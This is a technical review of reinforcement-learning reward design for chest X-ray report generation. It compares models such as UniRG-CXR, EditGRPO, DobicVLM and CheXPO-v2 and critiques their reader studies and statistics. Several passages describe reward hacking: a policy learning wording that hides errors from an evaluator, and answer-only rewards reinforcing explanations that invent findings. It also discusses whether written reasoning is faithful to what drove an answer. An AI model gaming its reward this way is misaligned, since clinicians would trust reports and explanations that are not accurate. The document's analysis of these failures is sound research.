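The second stage adds a reward for avoiding errors. CheXprompt, a score based on a language model, counts the errors in each report, and the added reward is

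$$R_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{\text{errors} + 1}.$$

Going from one error to none raises this from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Going from three errors to two raises it from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.083. Liu and colleagues give the new term a weight of 0.5, which halves both gains. If the three earlier terms keep their weights, the wrong-side report now loses about 0.40 instead of 0.15, provided CheXprompt detects the mistake.

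The effect of this curve depends on which reports the model samples together. Suppose four reports have 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors and are otherwise equally good. Their advantages are 1.65, −0.07, −0.64 and −0.93. A reward that simply subtracted a point per error would give 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The curve therefore favours the error-free report more strongly and leaves the report with one error near zero. But if the group contains only reports with two or three errors, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small difference in their rewards to what subtracting a point per error would give. The formula also doesn't weight errors by severity.

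Liu and colleagues use no KL penalty in the first stage but add one in the second, with a coefficient of 0.03. The reference model is the best model from the first stage, not the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy might learn wording that makes CheXprompt miss errors, or lower the error count in ways that undo some of the first stage's gains.

### What each part of the recipe added

Liu and colleagues removed these features one after another and measured the loss on MIMIC-CXR in 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better:

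| Stages | Reward | KL penalty | Loss compared with UniRG-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Combined | Yes | – |
| Two | Combined | No | 2.4% |
| One | Combined | No | 4.9% |
| One | Single metric | No | 11.4% |

Combining the metrics in the reward mattered most. This fits the earlier GRPO experiment with RadGraph-F1 as the only reward, which improved no other score. A model trained on BLEU alone also ended with a worse RadCliQ score than one trained on the full reward. When Liu and colleagues left CheXprompt out, the number of errors per report fluctuated during training without clearly falling, whereas it fell steadily with the full recipe.

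The UniRG-CXR study also tried a general recipe in which a language model judges each report. It reached only 0.77 in 1/RadCliQ, against 1.23 for UniRG-CXR. But the comparison favours UniRG-CXR, because RadCliQ is built largely from the metrics in its first-stage reward.

The comparison with SFT has a similar limitation. In a smaller experiment using only MIMIC-CXR, three passes of SFT gave 0.962, three passes of GRPO without SFT gave 0.950, and SFT followed by two passes of GRPO gave 1.110. GRPO alone did better than SFT on BERTScore and SembScore but worse on RadGraph-F1 (0.198 against 0.236), probably because RadGraph-F1 depends on the exact wording that SFT teaches. The combination is clearly best, but it also had more training, and Liu and colleagues did not run SFT for two further passes as a matched control.

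Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, provide some separate evidence for introducing rewards in stages. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a CheXbert F1 reward and a BLEU reward for wording. Using both rewards from the start gave an F1 of 0.510 and a BLEU-4 of 0.081, while adding the BLEU reward later gave 0.516 and 0.097. This is in the same direction as UniRG-CXR's result, but the 0.006 difference in F1 could be noise.

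### ReXrank and hospitals left out of training

*ReXrank* is a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports. It tests models on 10,000 examinations from ReXGradient, a private test set, and on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray. It ranks findings sections separately from full reports. In February 2026, UniRG-CXR had the best 1/RadCliQ score on all four datasets in both rankings. On ReXGradient and IU-Xray, it beat the previous best model by more than 50 per cent.

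Taking the reciprocal makes such leads look larger, since a 50 per cent rise in 1/RadCliQ corresponds to a fall of one third in RadCliQ. UniRG-CXR also trained on the training portions of all four datasets, so it could have learned to match the style of their reports. The improvement isn't confined to the metrics in the reward, because it did better on RaTEScore too, an automatic score that compares medical terms.

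To test the model on data from unfamiliar hospitals, Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU-Xray and evaluated it on that dataset and on 11,815 examinations from a private US collection.

| Model | IU-Xray, 1/RadCliQ | Private collection, 1/RadCliQ | Private collection, RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.195 |
| MedGemma | 1.48 | 0.92 | 0.154 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.154 |
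| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.124 |

UniRG-CXR leads the next-best model in the table by 36 per cent on IU-Xray and 21 per cent on the private collection, both from hospitals it had not trained on. These leads are substantial, but they don't show that GRPO was responsible, because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, and the table has no SFT-only version of UniRG-CXR.

The model also makes good use of earlier examinations. Liu and colleagues compared it with a program that copies the patient's previous report. At a patient's second examination, copying scored 0.81 on 1/RadCliQ, GPT-5 0.90, MAIRA-2 1.12 and UniRG-CXR 1.36. UniRG-CXR still scored higher than copying when the disease had progressed (1.26 against 0.82), so it wasn't just repeating the old report.

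The evidence on fairness is weaker because the CheXpert Plus test set has only 200 examinations. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by sex, age or race and concluded that the model is fair across these groups. But scores averaged 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women, a gap about as large as UniRG-CXR's lead over MedGemma on the private collection. Since a gap this large was not statistically significant, the lack of significant differences provides little reassurance that the model is fair.

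A model can rank first on a leaderboard without being ready for clinical use. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (2026), a paper from the ReXrank challenge, found that even the best models it tested wrote error-free reports for less than 45 per cent of abnormal cases. Microsoft's *UniRG* announcement describes the work as a research prototype not validated for clinical use.

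### Ratings by four radiologists

Four radiologists, two from the United States and one each from Canada and India, rated reports for CheXpert Plus cases on a scale of 1 to 5 and marked the errors. They saw the current and earlier X-rays and the reason for the examination.

| Model | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | All errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
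|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR's clearest advantage over GPT-5 was that it made about 40 per cent fewer clinically significant false findings. Its rating for factual accuracy was also more than half a point higher, but its total number of errors was almost the same. Its significant omissions were three times as common as its significant false findings. In one case, it reported only a small right effusion and an opacity in the right lung. The radiologist listed six significant omissions, including a left effusion and an enlarged heart.

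All the rates of significant errors are multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 readings per model, perhaps 30 reports read by each of the four radiologists. If so, UniRG-CXR had 35 significant false findings and GPT-5 had 59. A gap that large is probably real, but the order of the overall ratings, 3.92 and 3.77, could easily reverse with another sample of cases.

Liu and colleagues report agreement between radiologists as 0.54, which is an average of three kinds of correlation, not a kappa. Correlation measures whether two radiologists rank reports similarly, not whether one is consistently stricter, so they could correlate perfectly even if one scored every report a point lower. Agreement was lowest on factual accuracy, at 0.52, where UniRG-CXR had its largest lead.

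The radiologists preferred UniRG-CXR to three other systems, but they did not rate a version trained only with SFT, so their ratings don't show how much GRPO contributed. A model trained with SFT on the same half-million examinations might also have beaten GPT-5, which had no such specialised training and has since been superseded. The candidates included no human-written report, so the ratings can't show how the model compares with a radiologist.

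### One score for a whole report

UniRG-CXR's reward measures report quality in detail, but GRPO reduces it to one number per report and gives every token in the report the same advantage. Suppose the X-ray shows a left effusion and an enlarged heart. One sampled report correctly mentions the effusion but calls the heart normal, and the other samples miss both findings. The first report has the highest reward, so training makes all of it more probable, including the false sentence about the heart. Over many scans, sentences that tend to lower the score should become less probable. But this takes many samples, and a rare finding may have too few.

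Lu and colleagues try to direct the training signal to the words that matter. They multiply a report's advantage by a separate weight for each token:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i\,(1 + \beta\, s_{i,t}),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ measures how strongly the token affects CheXbert's detection of diseases that the reference report contains. Words such as "effusion" get a larger weight than "there is". To check the weights, they hid the tenth of the tokens with the highest weights, which changed CheXbert's labels in 32.7 per cent of cases. Hiding random tokens did so in 16.4 per cent.

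With the full training set, the weights raised F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.507 to 0.516, and GREEN, which was not in the reward, from 0.261 to 0.311. With a fifth of the data, chosen for variety, F1 was again 0.516, compared with 0.502 for plain GRPO, but GREEN was 0.258, lower than plain GRPO's 0.278, so it is unclear whether the weighting makes reports better in general. The weights also can't reverse the sign of an advantage, so the false sentence about the heart in the example above still becomes more probable.

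Lu and colleagues kept the language model frozen during SFT but trained the whole model during GRPO. The very large apparent gain from reinforcement learning over their SFT score of only 0.385 may therefore not come from the change in training signal alone.

A report-level reward also gives no signal when every report in a group receives the same reward. This happened in 35.5 per cent of Lu and colleagues' groups of eight, because CheXbert F1 can take only a few values when a report has one or two findings. Choosing scans on which the SFT model's reports disagreed reduced the share to 16.9 per cent. A composite reward such as UniRG-CXR's will rarely produce exact ties, but some of the differences it reinforces may be only in wording.

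### Correcting the samples during training

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) changes the samples instead of the weights. The model writes half of the reports in each group, and a program makes a corrected copy of each. The program extracts medical terms from the sampled report and the reference. If a sentence contradicts the reference, the program replaces it with the reference's sentence. It replaces or deletes a sentence with an unsupported finding, and if nothing needs removing, it adds a sentence for a finding the report missed.

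Suppose a sampled report has a reward of 1.2 and its corrected copy 1.5. EditGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if these two made up the group, their advantages would be −0.15 and +0.15. These advantages mostly cancel on the sentences the reports share, so training acts mainly on the corrected sentence. This is close to what Hu and colleagues achieved with DPO by editing the model's own reports. Ordinary GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. In EditGRPO, if no sample mentions a fracture, the program can add the sentence from the radiologist's report, and training can reinforce it.

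Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-CXR, with a reward that added RadGraph-F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore. The table gives the average of seven scores, including GREEN, on MIMIC-CXR and on two datasets from other hospitals.

| Training | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without SFT | 0.174 | – | – |
| SFT, three passes | 0.440 | 0.403 | 0.174 |
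| SFT, two passes, then GRPO | 0.423 | – | – |
| SFT, two passes, then Dr. GRPO | 0.453 | 0.416 | 0.193 |
| SFT, two passes, then EditGRPO | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.260 |

This comparison is better controlled than Microsoft's, because the SFT model received a third training pass where the others received reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO did worse than this SFT model, while Dr. GRPO did slightly better, and the edits added a little more than Dr. GRPO's lead over SFT. Both methods also beat SFT on hospitals outside the training data, an advantage that UniRG-CXR's tests could not establish. The amounts of computation still differ, because reinforcement learning has to generate reports as well as learn from them.

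Without SFT, GRPO drove the model towards reporting that nothing was wrong. Most chest X-rays in such collections show few abnormalities, so a standard normal report often earns a decent reward, and training stalls once all the sampled reports have the same content.

The edits have to be small. When the program corrected the whole report at once, the average fell to 0.438, slightly below SFT. Even with sentence-level edits, RadGraph-F1 was lower than after SFT (0.284 against 0.294), though GREEN rose from 0.358 to 0.383. No clinicians read the reports, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not match radiologists' assessments.

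### Comparing reports sentence by sentence

*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) compares two reports as unordered sets of sentences, because the order of findings in a report carries no diagnostic meaning. It turns each sentence into a vector and finds the distance to the nearest sentence in the other report. One reward, based on the Chamfer distance, averages these distances within each report and then averages the two results. Another, based on the Hausdorff distance, uses only the largest distance.

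If a generated report's only sentence exactly matches one of the reference's two sentences and is at a distance of 0.3 from the other, the average distance is 0 from the report to the reference and 0.15 from the reference to the report. The Chamfer distance is 0.075, so the reward is 0.925. The Hausdorff distance is 0.3, so its reward is 0.7. Missing a finding therefore lowers the Hausdorff reward four times as much as the Chamfer reward.

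Gulluk and colleagues tested both on three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with five random seeds. These are the averages over the models for findings sections on MIMIC-CXR:

| Training | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| GRPO, format reward only | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| GRPO, exact-match reward | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| GRPO, Chamfer reward | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
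| GRPO, Hausdorff reward | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

In the format-only row, GRPO ran without a reward for content and changed almost nothing, so the later gains come from the content rewards and not from the extra training steps. The exact-match reward made reports worse than SFT, perhaps because only short, standard normal reports match a reference word for word. This shows that Med-R1's right-or-wrong rewards transfer poorly to reports.

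The best reward depended on the dataset. On ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward gave the highest averages, but for the smallest model it lowered RadGraph-F1 from 0.247 to 0.224 while raising BERTScore. The sentence vectors it compares come from a general-purpose model, so sentences about a left and a right effusion may have similar vectors. Although the reward compares individual sentences, GRPO receives only the total score.

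### Rewards that depend on the image

All these rewards compare text with text. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, add one that uses the X-ray. Their method, VALOR, first trains LLaVA-Med with GRPO on text scores. In the second stage, a separate disease model with frozen weights measures how well each sampled report matches the image. VALOR ranks the reports by this similarity, so that four reports get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. It then combines this reward with the text reward, and weighting the two equally worked best.

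On IU-Xray, BLEU-1 was 38.4 after SFT, 41.6 after DPO, 55.6 after MMedPO, 59.0 after GRPO with text rewards and 61.2 after VALOR. Most of VALOR's improvement over SFT therefore came before the image reward was added. On MIMIC-CXR, the image reward raised BLEU-4 only from 1.45 to 1.55, and MMedPO still scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L, another overlap metric.

VALOR's CheXbert F1 on IU-Xray was 57.2, against 49.8 for MMedPO and 38.6 for the untrained model. Bose and colleagues don't list a figure for GRPO without the image reward alongside these. The MMedPO result must contain an error, because its precision is 47.2 and its recall 48.6, and an average F1 can't exceed their midpoint of 47.9. VALOR still gives each report a single reward, so the ranking may favour a report that fits the image better overall, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

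*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests more detailed feedback by rewarding the model for finding the right region and for describing it correctly. Rewarding the reasoning steps worked better than rewarding only the final report, and rewarding both worked best on most metrics. The paper also warns of reward hacking, in which the model locates regions more accurately without describing them better.

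### Better reports from the same visual features

In *Beyond Language Optimization* (November 2026), Zuo, Lu and colleagues asked whether GRPO improves what a model extracts from an X-ray or only how it uses that information. They trained Qwen3-VL with SFT and then GRPO, and swapped the image encoders of the SFT and GRPO models. CheXbert F1 and RadGraph-F1 hardly changed for either model. If GRPO had taught the encoder to detect more, the SFT model should have improved with the GRPO model's encoder.

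Of 178 disease findings in 100 test cases, GRPO corrected 44 that the SFT model had got wrong and introduced errors in 20 that it had got right. In over 70 per cent of the corrected findings, maps of which parts of the diseased region influenced the report looked much the same before and after GRPO. Such maps are only a rough guide, but the encoder swap also supports the conclusion that the reports improved mainly because the language side made better use of existing visual features. Patients benefit from a correct report either way, but this suggests a limit to what training with text rewards can achieve.

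Their remedy gives the encoder direct feedback about regions of the image. They train a copy of the model, the teacher, on questions such as whether a marked region shows consolidation. When the teacher answers correctly and the original model doesn't, they insert the teacher's features for that region into the original model. If this makes the correct answer more probable, they keep the case and train a small added network to reproduce those features. Another loss term discourages changes to features elsewhere in the image.

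After SFT and GRPO, MedGemma had a micro-averaged CheXbert F1 of 60.4 and a RadGraph-F1 of 27.3. The new method raised these to 63.0 and 28.5, whereas copying the teacher's features without checking them lowered the CheXbert score to 56.5. The most striking change was in consolidation, where F1 rose from 0 to 37.2. The SFT and GRPO model had correctly reported none of the 199 cases in the test set, and the new method found about 64. F1 on the ten findings that the method didn't target barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.6.

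This extra training used 38,552 questions with marked regions for the teacher, information the GRPO model never had. Zuo and colleagues did not test how much SFT on the same questions would have helped, and no radiologists judged the reports. Their method therefore supplements the report-level reward with new labels but does not change GRPO's single score.

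## Blinded expert review of reports from reward-trained models (CXRMate-2 and DobicVLM)

The radiologists who rated UniRG-CXR compared it only with other models. Three radiologists compared reports generated by CXRMate-2, a chest X-ray model from the Australian research agency CSIRO, with reports written by radiologists. They preferred the radiologist's report in more than half of their judgements but agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

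PulseAugur's *CXRMate-2 model generates clinically acceptable chest X-ray reports*, an automatically written summary of the 2026 preprint, describes the training as reinforcement learning that makes generated reports closer in meaning to radiologists' reports. The summary doesn't mention GRPO, so the study is better read as a test of reward training in general. An earlier CXRMate model used self-critical sequence training with RadGraph as the reward. This training method uses the same baseline as the method of Xiao and colleagues instead of GRPO's group average.

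*Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, a conference abstract by Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues, describes the reader study. The abstract doesn't name the model, but the same ten people wrote the CXRMate-2 preprint. The team chose 120 X-ray studies to cover eight common findings. For each study, the three radiologists saw the two reports in random order without knowing which was which. They chose one report or neither, and gave precision, recall or readability as the reason.

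Readers preferred the radiologist's report in 57 per cent of the 360 evaluations. In the other 43 per cent, they preferred the generated report or had no preference, which counted as "acceptable". Readers preferred the radiologists' reports more often for recall (how completely they covered the findings) and precision, and the generated reports more often for readability. The readers didn't compare CXRMate-2 with a version trained only by SFT, so we can't tell from these results whether the reward training helped.

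### 43 or 45 per cent

PulseAugur gives the preprint's figure as 45 per cent. If both figures refer to 360 evaluations, they differ by about seven judgements (155 against 162). Neither text explains the difference, but the team has revised the preprint at least once, and a few changed cases or a different way of averaging would be enough to produce it. The difference is smaller than the sampling error. The 95 per cent interval around 43 per cent runs from about 37 to 49, after allowing for the three readings of each study not being independent.

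The preprint also found no significant difference in preference for most findings, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of report are equally good. Eight findings in 120 studies make an average of 15 studies, or 45 evaluations, per finding. Even if all 45 were independent and there were no ties, readers could prefer the radiologist's report in 29 of them (64 per cent) without the difference being significant. The differences in acceptability between findings are just as uncertain. Acceptability was 46 per cent for simple pleural effusion and 33 per cent for pulmonary congestion, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

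Tanno and colleagues also found 43 per cent for Flamingo-CXR's US cases in 2023, by the same definition. The cases and readers differed, so the match doesn't mean that the field has made no progress. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* reports a better result for generated reports, but in a smaller comparison of only ten cases. Six physicians split their overall votes almost evenly between the generated and original reports, slightly favouring the generated ones.

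### What slight agreement means

All three radiologists agreed on 36 per cent of the studies, and kappa was 0.128. The two figures fit together if each evaluation is reduced to acceptable or not acceptable. In the 64 per cent of studies without full agreement, two readers were on one side and one on the other, so one of the three possible pairs of readers agreed. Pairs therefore agreed in $0.36 + 0.64/3 \approx 57$ per cent of cases. Two readers who each accepted 43 per cent of the reports at random would agree in $0.43^2 + 0.57^2 \approx 51$ per cent. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieved:

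$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.13.$$

The 43 per cent is an average over readers who mostly accepted different reports, so it can't be read as the share of reports that are good enough. On the same yes-or-no basis, the published figures imply that at most 22 per cent of the generated reports were accepted by all three radiologists, and at least 64 per cent by one or more. A paper could report any of these three numbers from the same votes. Tanno and colleagues report one figure that requires raters to agree. In 38 per cent of abnormal cases from MIMIC-CXR, both raters judged the original report better.

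Low agreement also affects any plan to train on such votes. If kappa is taken as the correlation between two single readers, $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of $k$ readers would be:

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.128$, three readers give a reliability of 0.31, and reaching 0.8 would take 28 readers per pair. If each reader spent a minute on each of 10,000 pairs, the reading would take more than 4,600 hours in total. DPO can tolerate some of this noise, though the noise shrinks the preference the model learns. Noise matters more in a test set, because developers use it to decide which of two models is better.

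The recorded reasons may be more useful for training than the votes. A DPO dataset built from overall preferences would include many pairs in which readers preferred the generated report for its readability, which is already its strength. Developers could instead keep only the choices that readers justified by recall or precision. But radiologists don't fully agree on omissions. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists marked errors in 200 reports, half generated and half original, on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. Their agreement on omissions, measured by a version of Kendall's tau, was 0.386 (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.55).

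### DobicVLM's correct terms and wrong impressions

Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, used GRPO with a reward made of simple rules. They started from MedGemma-4B and ran SFT on about 1,000 chest X-rays with reports from one health facility. GRPO followed for one pass over part of the same data, with six sampled reports per X-ray and a small KL penalty towards the SFT model. The reward is

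$$R = 0.30\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{checklist}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{overlap}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{length}}.$$

The structure term is 1 if the report has the four required headings and 0 otherwise. The checklist term is the share of listed anatomical terms, such as "cardiac silhouette" and "lung fields", that the report mentions. The overlap term compares the generated impression with the radiologist's using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The length term penalises very short and very long reports.

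Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, then rated reports on 69 other cases without knowing which model had written them. They compared each report with the radiologist's.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma-4B | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the impression | 10.7% | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 82.3% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Absence of hallucinations | 41.0% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
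| Completeness | 70.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1% | 48.3% | 30.9% |

The percentages are hard to interpret because Adewuyi and colleagues define each score as the mean of ratings from 1 to 5, but label the figures acceptance rates in their table and give no cut-off. If 27.2 per cent is an acceptance rate, readers accepted roughly one impression in four. If it is a mean rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average was about 2.1 out of 5. Their discussion supports the first reading, since they explain that the physicians rejected reports for minor omissions or for misjudging severity. That strictness may explain some of the gap between the terminology and impression scores.

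Whichever reading is right, the GRPO rewards can't have created the gap, because untuned MedGemma already scored 83.2 on terminology and 26.3 on the impression. The rewards may explain why training did so little to close it. The impression score improved by 0.9 points, which is two or three ratings out of 276 if each model received that many, and fewer than one if 276 is the total for all three models.

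Suppose the radiologist's impression is "small left pleural effusion", and every sampled report has the right headings, the right length and every term on the checklist. A report with the same impression gets a reward of 1. A report that reads "small right pleural effusion" shares three of the four words in order, for an overlap of 0.75 and a total reward of 0.91. A correct report that reads "a little fluid around the left lung" shares only "left" and gets 0.71. GRPO would favour the report with the wrong side over the correct report with different wording.

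The other parts of the reward don't correct this. Once all six samples have the headings and an acceptable length, the heading and length terms no longer affect the advantages. The checklist gives the same credit for "cardiac silhouette normal" whether or not the heart is enlarged, because no part of the reward uses the X-ray.

SFT may have introduced a separate problem. Adewuyi and colleagues flipped training images with a probability of 0.3 to add variety. If these were left-right flips and the reports were unchanged, an effusion on the patient's left would sometimes appear on the right while the report still said "left".

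The largest change from MedGemma was a 17.4-point fall in the score for appropriate referral, meaning correct advice on follow-up or further imaging. The fall is probably too large to be due to chance. Adewuyi and colleagues plausibly attribute it to an overlap term that covers only the impression, so the model is not rewarded for recommendations elsewhere in the report. Completeness also fell slightly, which they explain by saying they deliberately favoured accuracy over exhaustive reporting. This is less convincing, because nearly a third of the reward was for mentioning more anatomy.

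They also say GRPO enforces structure and anatomical coverage better than SFT alone. The physicians never saw reports from the SFT model, so the reader study can't support this claim or show whether SFT or GRPO caused the loss on referrals.

### How the criterion sets the percentage

Hwang and colleagues obtained much higher figures in *Clinical validation of a generative artificial intelligence model for chest radiograph reporting*, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. Seven thoracic radiologists judged 88.4 per cent of the generated reports acceptable, and 89.2 per cent of those written by radiologists. The model, KARA-CXR, combines an abnormality classifier with a caption generator. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* reports that the developers trained the model on 8.8 million reports from 42 institutions, and mentions no preference or reward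 stage.

KARA-CXR's 88 per cent and CXRMate-2's 43 per cent measure different things. Hwang and colleagues' readers judged each report separately, so the generated report and the radiologist's could both pass. In the CXRMate-2 study, readers compared the two reports, so a usable generated report failed if the radiologist's was slightly better, and a dangerous one passed if the radiologist's was equally bad.

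Counting ties as successes also raises the score in a pairwise comparison. In the comparison by Samokhin and colleagues, 60 of the 100 pairs were ties, so by the CXRMate-2 definition the DPO version was acceptable in 93 per cent of cases and the original model in 67 per cent.

In Hwang and colleagues' study, the 88.4 per cent includes reports that needed minor revision. The readers judged 66.8 per cent of the generated reports and 75.7 per cent of the radiologists' usable without any change, which widened the gap from less than one point to almost nine. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) notes that the comparison with radiologists covered emergency patients, health check-ups and outpatients, but not intensive care. The generated reports also identified more of the X-rays with abnormalities that needed attention (81.2 per cent against 59.4),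 but raised more false alarms. Specificity, the share of the other X-rays correctly left unflagged, was 81.0 per cent against 93.6. Most of the radiologists surveyed didn't think the model was reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

*CPVB-RG* (2026) similarly uses a looser category, with radiologists judging 89.6 per cent of 135 generated reports "overall correct". This category combines the 60.7 per cent that were completely correct with the 28.9 per cent that had minor omissions. The readings weren't independent, because one radiologist assessed each report and two others reviewed that assessment.

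In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied both of Hwang and colleagues' thresholds to several models. Three thoracic radiologists read reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of report | Usable as is or after minor revision | Usable as is | Unacceptable miss of clinical significance | Clear language |
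|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 74.3% | 43.5% | 13.9% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 84.5% | 58.2% | 5.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 71.4% | 42.9% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6% | 37.3% | 24.5% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 63.7% | 39.7% | 25.9% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 41.1% | 25.3% | 43.0% | 88.0% |

Under the stricter threshold, the readers accepted only 43.5 per cent of the reports written by radiologists. The threshold also affects how the models rank, with MAIRA-2 ahead of MedVersa in the first column and behind it in the second. MedGemma's 71.4 per cent is not directly comparable with the 26.3 per cent its 4-billion-parameter version received for impressions in the DobicVLM study, because the cases, readers and question were all different.

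Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports but had by far the most unacceptable misses. MedGemma's reports were the least clear, but it missed less than every other model except AIRead. Rewarding readable text or correct terminology could therefore improve one column of this table without changing the others.

AIRead beat the radiologists under both thresholds. Its maker, Soombit.ai, also makes KARA-CXR and is one of the affiliations of Lim and colleagues' team. The radiologists wrote their reports during routine emergency work, some of it during a national doctors' strike that increased the workload. Their median report was five words long, compared with 275 for MedGemma, so readers may have been able to guess which reports a person had written even with the source hidden.

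## Whether the written reasoning can be trusted (CheXPO-v2)

Many VLMs trained with GRPO write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor might use that text to decide whether to trust the answer. Whether the text deserves that role depends on four separate properties:

- **Medically correct:** its general claims are true, for example that fluid around the lung blunts the costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm.
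- **Matches the image:** the angle it calls blunted really is blunted on this X-ray.
- **Supports the answer:** the findings it lists are reasons for the answer the model gives.
- **Faithful:** those findings are what in fact led the model to its answer.

A doctor can check everything about the written reasoning except its faithfulness by reading it alongside the image. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, because a model can write a flawless explanation for an answer it actually based on the wording of the question or on a chest tube in the image.

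*Journey Before Destination*, by Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, points out that a model can reach the right answer through steps that don't match the image, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Their term "visual faithfulness" covers only whether the description matches the image, not whether it led to the answer.

### How a reward for the answer reinforces a wrong explanation

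Suppose an X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion and a heart of normal size. The model samples four responses to the question "Is there a pleural effusion?", and a program gives 1 point for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left costophrenic angle is blunted, which suggests an effusion. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The heart is enlarged, which suggests an effusion. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
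| The left costophrenic angle is blunted, which suggests scarring. | No | 0 | −1 |
| The lungs are clear. | No | 0 | −1 |

When the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces an explanation that invents an enlarged heart as strongly as a correct one. It also makes a true observation, such as a blunted costophrenic angle, less probable when the model follows it with the wrong conclusion. Training makes invented findings rarer only if they lead to wrong answers, so it doesn't penalize a false explanation if the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

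### Rewarding relations between findings

In *CheXPO-v2*, Liang, An and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding only the answer in GRPO encourages long, convoluted reasoning that doctors can't verify. They add a reward for the medical content of the reasoning.

CheXPO-v2 starts from Phi-4-multimodal, a general-purpose VLM, and takes its data from MIMIC-CXR and three public datasets derived from it. The questions concern a whole X-ray, a marked region or the difference between two X-rays. GPT-4o wrote about 640,000 chains of reasoning for SFT. It was given the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, and told to write as if all the evidence came from the image. The reference reasoning therefore justifies an answer GPT-4o already had.

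To find hard questions for GRPO, Liang and colleagues ran the SFT model on about 10,000 training questions and kept about 3,000 that it got wrong or got right with low confidence. Training on 1,000 of these, spread evenly over the question types, gave 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.2 per cent for 1,000 random questions.

To calculate the reward, one program extracts medical entities from the reasoning, and another links them with three kinds of relation: "located at", "suggestive of" and "modify". Each response then gets

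$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,J_{\text{entities}} + 0.5\,J_{\text{relations}},$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard index, the share of all items in the response or the reference reasoning that appear in both. If the reference for the example reads "The left costophrenic angle is blunted, which suggests an effusion", it contains three entities (the angle, "blunted" and "effusion") and two relations ("blunted" modifies the angle and suggests an effusion).

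| Response | Entities | Relations | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunted angle, effusion (yes) | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| Enlarged heart, effusion (yes) | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Blunted angle, scarring (no) | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| Clear lungs (no) | 0/5 | 0/3 | 0.00 | −1.16 |

The correct explanation now gets a much larger advantage than the one that invents an enlarged heart. But the invented explanation still gets a positive advantage, because a right answer earns as much reward as perfect reasoning.

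The relations also differ greatly in medical value. The SFT model omitted "x-ray located at chest" in 80 per cent of the cases where the reference had it, and CheXPO-v2 omitted it in 71 per cent. For "effusions located at pleural", which matters more to a doctor, the omission rate fell only from 90 to 88 per cent. None of the three relations marks a finding as absent, so unless the extraction programs handle negation another way, "there is an effusion" and "there is no effusion" could earn similar credit.

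### More right answers, but not better explained ones

GPT-4o graded the reasoning against the reference. The third column below divides the second by the first.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with fully correct reasoning | Share of right answers | Average length of reasoning |
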